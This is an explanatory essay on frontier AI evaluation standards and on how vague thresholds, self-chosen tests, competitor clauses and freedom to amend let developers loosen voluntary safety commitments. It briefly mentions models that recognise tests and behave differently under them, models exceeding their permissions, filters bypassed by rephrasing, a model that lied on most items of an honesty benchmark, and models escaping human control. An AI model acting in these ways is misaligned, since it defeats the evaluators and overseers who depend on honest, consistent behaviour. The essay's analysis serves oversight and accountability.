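# Common evaluation standards for frontier AI, and how their absence lets developers opt out of voluntary commitments

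## What evaluations, voluntary commitments and standards are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Since 2023, companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have promised governments and the public that they will test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and act on the results. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a developer to make. Many developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that these frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where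 they set their thresholds and what follows when a model reaches one.

### Evaluations

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can stop it from doing. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses the word for the whole measurement process, including the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and the reporting of results.

One worry about AI models is that someone with no training could use one in place of an expert adviser and produce a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a safer version of this scenario with large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading models of the day (77 people) or the internet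 alone (76 people). For eight weeks, participants worked by themselves in a real laboratory, without protocols or instructors, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people would finish the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three.

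The comparison group makes this result informative because evaluators of misuse want to know the "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what the same person could do with a search engine. The study found no significant uplift, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. Participants with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

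Hong and colleagues tested the capabilities of models without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters or protection against theft. Evaluators test safeguards by leaving them switched on and trying to defeat them. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary. If the testers find no way through, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, since a team with more time or better access might have found one.

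Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. An evaluator might give a model an ordinary programming task and check whether it exceeds its permissions. Propensity is hard to measure because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, a problem that Bengio and colleagues describe for evaluations in general. A good result on one type of test provides little evidence about the others. A model may be able to help with a weapon and have no tendency to volunteer that help, but have filters that a user can bypass simply by rephrasing the request. A developer that promises to "test for biological risk" therefore hasn't specified which types of test it will run.

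### If-then promises

In most safety promises for frontier models, the developer commits to named safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example, again involving a novice, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get at them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

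Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same promise as people who think such models will never arrive, because the sceptics expect to pay for little more than the testing.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the "then" in an if-then commitment. Developers write thresholds in words, which someone has to turn into a test with a yes-or-no result. Karnofsky describes a range of such tests. The most realistic is an experiment nobody can run, in which novices with some money, basic equipment and the model try to make the actual weapon while a control group tries without the model. Next come laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins, like the one Hong and colleagues ran, which are slow and expensive. The least realistic are question sets, which are quick and cheap and were the most common choice when Karnofsky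 wrote. They are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. Coefficient Giving describes this as the difference between ruling risks out and ruling them in, and has asked for harder tests that can rule them in.

A second study of novices, with models of the same generation, shows how much the choice matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested only work done on a computer. Their 57 participants worked on biology problems from eight test sets, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Most (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models'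 safeguards.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model can "meaningfully assist" novices with biological weapons. Because the promise doesn't name a test, the developer could honestly conclude from the laboratory trial that the model is below the threshold, or from the computer-based study that it is above it. The laboratory trial is closer to the act that people fear. The computer-based study is better at detecting an effect, but answering questions about viruses is very different from making one. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither shows what current models can do.

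Even if evaluators agreed on a set of tasks, their results could still differ, because results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. In the computer-based study, the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so an evaluator who tested only the novices would have underestimated the models.

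Vagueness does not always favour the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But the companies chose to do this, and a commitment with an undefined "if" would not have required it.

### The promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden administration a set of voluntary commitments, and eight more followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists internal and external testing before release first. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI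 Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. At the same summit 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years after Seoul, a common framework for evaluation was still only a promise. On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which committed them to such a framework and to common technical standards to support it. Counts of the signatories differ because the list kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each.

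### Benchmarks, guides, standards and laws

People use "standard" loosely for several things that bind a developer to very different degrees.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, is an example. It produces a score, but the reader has to decide what score is too high.

A best-practice guide gives advice on how to test well. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* collects several points on which government institutes agree, including that evaluators should state their objective before they start and report how uncertain their results are. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could both follow that advice fully and still reach opposite answers about the same threshold.

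A technical standard is a specification exact enough for an outsider to check whether a tester has met it. A standard for the novice trial would have to fix the number of participants, their background, the length of the trial, the comparison group, the state of the filters and the amount of training in using the model. To settle an if-then promise, it would also have to fix how large a difference counts as crossing the threshold. A common evaluation standard here means an agreed specification that several developers and jurisdictions use. It covers the test, who runs it and how they report it.

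A legal requirement is a duty that a state can enforce, whereas a developer may be free to ignore even a very precise technical standard. Legal requirements are often less precise than standards, because legislators tend to write duties in general terms and leave the detail to other documents. The EU's AI Act works this way, with a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet its obligations.

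Four public bodies do much of the work on frontier evaluations:

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and develops methods for doing so.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, helps companies evaluate models before release if they choose to take part, as its parent agency NIST explains; its name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).
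- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU, the UK and the US included; until the end of 2025 it was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### Three ways of opting out

A developer can opt out of a voluntary commitment by not signing it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had both signed commitments in Seoul, and Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so a developer that declines one text does not necessarily reject evaluation altogether.

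A developer can also sign a commitment and then interpret it loosely. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, and in the Paris Call developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". A developer can instead withdraw its promise later or make it conditional. The Seoul text allows for this, since companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they give their reasons publicly. A competitor clause makes a developer's promise conditional on what rival developers do.

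The claim at issue is that the lack of common standards makes all of this easier. A company that declines to sign can say that its own tests are just as good, and there is no agreed test to compare them with. Loose reading is easier because the developer picks the test, and, as the two novice studies illustrate, the choice of test often determines the result. When a company revises its promise, outsiders struggle to show that the new version is weaker if neither version names a measurable result. A competitor clause requires someone to judge whether a rival's model is as dangerous or its safeguards as weak, which is guesswork when every company measures differently.

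The absence of common standards plausibly lets developers opt out of voluntary commitments, but the evidence so far does not establish this. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that no standardised external audits exist. Both facts are consistent with the claim, but they do not show that one causes the other. A company might avoid a commitment because it fears losing ground to competitors or dislikes the legal exposure, and a better test would remove neither reason. A common standard could make it harder to act on those reasons if outsiders could compare a developer's results with a specification that its rivals had also accepted.

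## Finding the ways out in a voluntary commitment

Voluntary commitments often contain exits, meaning phrases that let a developer avoid what the commitment seems to demand without breaking it. A reader can find them in advance by asking five things about each commitment: when the duty begins, which test shows that it has begun, who interprets the result, whether the duty depends on other companies, and who can rewrite the commitment. Several exits exist for good reasons, so finding one does not prove bad faith, and anyone who wants to remove one will have to address the reasons for it.

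### Five exits

A threshold is undefined if two honest people can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was once "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but a later version says only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The revision, which Zhu (2026) noted in *Silent Revision*, a study of how safety frameworks change, removed both the number and the comparison period. Under the newer wording, a developer whose research has sped up by half can call that substantial or not. It can also count recent years, when AI was already helping, as part of the historical rate.

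Some thresholds are only partly defined. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. This sets a baseline, but OpenAI has not defined how much assistance counts as meaningful, and the two novice studies differed on that point.

Developers openly defend choosing their own tests, which gives them a way out of their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet name the evaluations that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that this leaves "flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated". The policy was more specific until October 2024, when the company stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and replaced details such as a fixed share of computing power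 for elicitation with more general requirements. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These difficulties are real, but without predefined tests nobody outside the company can tell, before the tests run, which result would oblige it to act.

Even a well-specified test leaves open who interprets the result. Under Anthropic's policy, "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The RSO, or Responsible Scaling Officer, is an Anthropic employee. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

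METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had in mid-July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had judged that they had not. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers publish their opinion but have no vote. The company must commission a full external review only if its report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for a review in other cases.

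OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements".

The last way out is to amend the commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their frameworks as a "living document". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.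 In the current text, Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic had reserved the right to change its earlier promise, so changing it was not a breach. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company writing in a personal capacity, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. It also concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for something more binding.

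Developers can amend a threshold while a model is approaching it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic published the change with its reasons. Four months later it concluded that it had met the narrower definition anyway, but readers in July could not have known whether the amendment would let Anthropic avoid the threshold.

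### The Seoul commitments

The text that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 has four of these exits. Signatories agree to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, but each company decides for itself which risks meet that description. The text limits this discretion somewhat. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the text sets no numerical threshold and doesn't list risks that every signatory must cover.

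Companies also agree to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which lets them choose the tests. They will continue developing and deploying a model only "if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, so they also judge the results. The fourth way out is that they can revise their approaches, which "may evolve".

The pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds is closer to a promise to stop when the company itself concludes that it should than to an unconditional one, because the company sets the thresholds, picks the tests and interprets the results.

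The text has no competitor clause, but nothing prevents a company from putting one in the framework it writes to fulfil the commitments. Anthropic signed in Seoul and now makes some of its promises to delay depend on its rivals. Whether this is consistent with the commitments is open to argument, and the text names nobody who could settle the question. The text allows companies' approaches to meeting the commitments to evolve, but a strict reader could say that a promise to stop is one of the commitments themselves.

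The simplest duty, publishing a framework, is also the easiest for outsiders to check. They need no test to see whether a document exists, so a failure to publish is more obvious than a breach of a threshold would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. The total exceeds the original sixteen because more companies signed later.

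### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of November 2026 goes further than the Seoul text on measurement. It promises a common framework that will focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. If they did all this, developers would have much less room to choose their own tests. But the Call sets no date for any of it and does not define which findings are sensitive.

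The full text that the Dutch government published is much weaker on outside testing. Developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside evaluation today could argue that continuing to refuse it is consistent with its existing practices. The proportionality condition is also circular, because the developer would presumably rely on its own estimate of the risk, which outside evaluators are supposed to check.

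Elsewhere the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. This promise is stronger, but it covers only standards that a competent national authority has established or recognised, so signatories have no standards to comply with where no authority has done so.

The Call has no capability thresholds. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, but the text does not specify when they would have to use them. It has no competitor clause and does not explain how a signatory might change its promise or leave. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French group, judged that the Call lacks teeth. The wording on outside testing and thresholds supports this judgment, although the promise of common standards goes further than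 the Seoul text.

Anyone who wants to hold a company to the Call must first establish that it signed. The page of the Prime Minister of Canada includes Sakana AI in its list of companies, names four civil society signatories, and says the statement is still open to new endorsements. The later Dutch page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Neither page explains why a company is missing. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. A drafter can easily avoid these discrepancies by naming one authoritative text and one register of signatories.

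### Anthropic's clauses, scenario by scenario

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current. Appendix A of the policy describes three scenarios, each with a finding about rivals and what Anthropic will do in response.

Two of them depend on a model being "highly capable", meaning that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if capabilities normally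 advanced by a factor of nine in a year, they would have to advance by a factor of 81.

*Anthropic in the lead.* If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The evidence has to cover every competitor, including their unreleased models and unannounced plans. The duty also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which a delay makes more likely by giving rivals time to catch up.

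*Competitors have strong safety measures.* If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, "as far as we can tell", and delay until it does. Because the evidence must cover all of these competitors, one secretive competitor is enough to keep this duty from applying.

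*General upleveling* applies when a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything, which makes this the weakest of the duties. It is also the easiest finding to reach because the evidence concerns only one measure at one company, although a rival's costs are rarely public.

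Neither duty to delay applies when several companies are close to a highly capable model and at least one of them is careless or merely opaque. Anthropic rewrote its policy with that kind of race in mind. Its own plans would still apply in such a race, including protections against biological misuse at least as strong as the present ones. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to do so.

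Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario it is in, partly because developers' tests differ. OpenAI's closest threshold is its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Suppose that OpenAI's research is running at three times its old speed. OpenAI may well have a highly capable model by Anthropic's definition, but it is still short of Critical on its own measure of speed. If OpenAI then truthfully announced that it had not reached Critical, Anthropic would learn very little about which scenario applied.

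Safeguards are just as hard to compare. If one company's filters survive a week of attacks by its own staff and another's fail after three months of attacks by outsiders, the results do not show whose filters are better.

Secrecy makes these problems worse. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with extensive access to private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Other companies have the same motive, so the facts that a competitor clause depends on are the ones that competitors most want to hide. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant.

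Events in November 2026 brought the first scenario close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. If a highly capable model is imminent, whether the duty to delay applies depends entirely on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic is free to pause outside the three scenarios, so the pause alone does not show whether it thought one of them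 applied.

Another provision about rivals, in the body of the policy, works in the developer's favour. Anthropic may go ahead even when the industry's overall risk is high, partly on the ground that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. It then has to publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. These are useful checks on procedure, but the comparison with competitors still rests on the same thin evidence.

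The research institute GovAI had mixed views on the new approach. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its researchers preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but they worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI's clause and the burden of proof

OpenAI's clause is shorter and has four conditions. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Outsiders can most easily check the public acknowledgement. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement about another company's system, and neither "high-risk" nor "comparable safeguards"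 has a measure.

A lack of evidence about rivals has opposite effects under the two companies' clauses. OpenAI needs such evidence before it can loosen its safeguards, so without it the requirements stay as they are, whereas Anthropic needs it before its duties to delay begin, so without it those duties never start. Better measurement under a common standard would not always encourage caution, because comparable test results could start Anthropic's duties but could also give OpenAI the proof it needs to relax. A drafter who has to accept a competitor clause should therefore specify what happens when the evidence is missing, and set a minimum level of safeguards that applies whatever rivals do.

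Some clauses about competitors are harder to spot. Many developers measure a model's danger by how much it adds to what existing tools can do. If "existing" means whatever is on the market today, a rival's careless release raises the baseline, so the same model counts as less dangerous. OpenAI prevents this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

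Some voluntary commitments don't depend on rivals making them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled that Anthropic, which he runs, had committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's.

### How common the exits are

The examples so far come from a few documents, and two studies have looked at the field as a whole.

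Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

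Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is another example of the undefined threshold. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so missing science does not explain the whole gap.

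The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, so a low score partly reflects how new the industry is. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's rating is out of date because it covers version 2.2 of its framework.

Zhu's September 2026 study examines how the promises change, which a single rating cannot show. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the same twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, from seven developers. In total, he traced 710 individual commitments from the older version in each pair to the newer one. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. He then checked whether a reader of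 the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would have learned of the change.

Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The accounts gave no indication of 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Zhu counts both groups as "silent" changes, which gives his headline figure of 64%, though the 30% figure is closer to the everyday meaning of the word.

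Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Accounts of the changes failed to fully identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, OpenAI weakened an early promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which survives only as a discretionary clause. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

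The 75% excludes 173 entirely new commitments. Counting those, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The balance also differs by company. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, while Meta's 2026 revision strengthened slightly more than it weakened and added 57. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 dropped. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

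Zhu acknowledges that no second person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had designed the scheme, settled the disputes. In a small sample, two other Claude models agreed with the final codes 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time on how fully it did so. This is another reason to trust the 30% figure more than the 64% figure. Neither figure shows that companies hid anything on purpose, since people who write changelogs may simply describe the parts they worked on.

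Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, would meet this requirement. Anthropic is the only one of the twelve to publish redlines. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.0. For one smaller revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the written accounts missed two.

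### Closing the exits

A list of changes makes an amendment visible but does not prevent it. A technical standard can specify the threshold, the test and who reads the result, but a company that adopted it voluntarily can still amend its own framework to drop the standard or switch to a weaker one. Preventing this requires someone other than the developer to have the power to refuse a change.

Existing law does not yet go that far. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. But according to Zhu, the same law lets the developer modify the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the developer can change what it is obliged to do.

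| Exit | Example of the wording | Provision that would close it | Can a technical standard supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined threshold | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A measurable result, with a stated size of effect and a dated baseline | Yes |
| Self-chosen test | "flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated" | A named test and procedure, fixed before testing starts | Yes |
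| Self-judged result | "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | A pass-or-fail rule that an independent evaluator applies | Yes, if it specifies who judges as well as how |
| Competitor clause | "we may adjust our requirements" | A minimum that applies whatever rivals do, a shared measure for comparing them, and a rule for missing evidence | Yes, for developers that adopt the whole standard |
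| Freedom to amend | "may evolve" | A law, contract or regulator that can refuse a change, with advance notice and a full list of changes | **No** |

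## Judging the reasons developers give for declining or withdrawing

Developers that decline or withdraw a safety commitment often give reasons. Those reasons matter to anyone drafting a common evaluation standard, because a standard can only win over companies whose objections it addresses. Three questions help in judging a stated reason.

One test of a reason is whether the developer gave it at the time of the decision. Outsiders can check a reason published with the decision against what the company did before and afterwards, though early publication doesn't prove that the reason is sincere. A reason that appears months later, or that commentators supply on the company's behalf, may be a rationalisation.

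*Would a common standard remove the developer's reason?* An agreed procedure would resolve a complaint that nobody knows how to run a test, but even an excellent test would not resolve a complaint that a regulator has exceeded its powers.

A developer that has accepted similar tests elsewhere probably objects to the terms of this commitment, such as who enforces it or what else it includes. But the tests have to be closely similar. A developer isn't being inconsistent if it accepts a private test with no consequences but refuses a public one that could block a launch.

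### Meta, Google and xAI on the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers severe risks and applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, and eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign it. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as writing that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared other businesses' concern that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

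Meta therefore gave its reasons at the time, and it had given similar ones before. Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible* (2025) reports that on 4 February 2025, when the Code was still a draft, Kaplan called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. Euronews (2025) reported that he also accused the EU of adding rules that go beyond the AI Act, and said Meta would not sign the draft as it stood. Meta complained about the Code's scope both times, which is some evidence that the complaint was sincere, but it had already made the complaint before it saw the final text.

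A common evaluation standard would answer only part of Kaplan's complaint. Developers would find it hard to call a published procedure infeasible if several of them had carried it out, and exact tests would reduce uncertainty about how to comply. But a standard would not settle the complaint about scope, which concerns how much the Commission may ask for under the Act, because even a precise test can demand more than the Act allows. In his July statement, Kaplan did not identify any particular test as faulty.

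Meta has accepted other commitments, including the ones in Seoul in 2024. In July 2026 it also signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). So Meta does not reject every European code, or every detailed technical one. We can infer little about safety testing from this, though, because marking an image is very different from testing whether a model can help to build a weapon. The timing also differed, since Meta signed the labelling code five days before the labelling duties took effect but refused the general-purpose Code a year before the EU AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI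 Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and they cover Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

Google criticised the draft Code in the same month as Meta. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reported that Google executive Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction". But Google agreed to sign on 30 July 2025, while still warning about unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The two companies made similar public complaints but chose differently, so a complaint alone is a poor guide to whether a company will sign.

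xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only part of the Code. Its statement, which The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes, accepted that the Act and the Code have "a portion that promotes AI safety". It called requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as over-reach. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows xAI under the safety and security chapter alone, which means that xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

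A common evaluation standard would not have removed any of xAI's stated objections, because xAI accepted the chapter on safety and objected to the rest. Meta could also have signed only that chapter. Kaplan's statement is about the Code as a whole, so it is unclear whether Meta objected to safety testing, the copyright rules or both.

xAI signed a chapter on safety but still argued that a limit in its own safety framework did not apply to one of its models. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, xAI's new framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI said the threshold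 did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The framework included a named test and an exact threshold, but xAI could still argue about which models they covered. A standard could remove that argument by listing the models it applies to and including a rule for exceptions.

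### The companies missing from the Paris Call

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November 2026, as Stanciuc reported, and the Dutch government does not list xAI among the signatories. None of the three appears to have explained its absence publicly. Without a stated reason, nobody can judge whether a common standard would have removed it.

The companies' other commitments are still informative. On 29 September 2026, six weeks before the Paris meeting, the heads of Google and Meta signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, as did Musk for xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board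 committee to review the auditors' reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House did not announce a way to enforce the accord.

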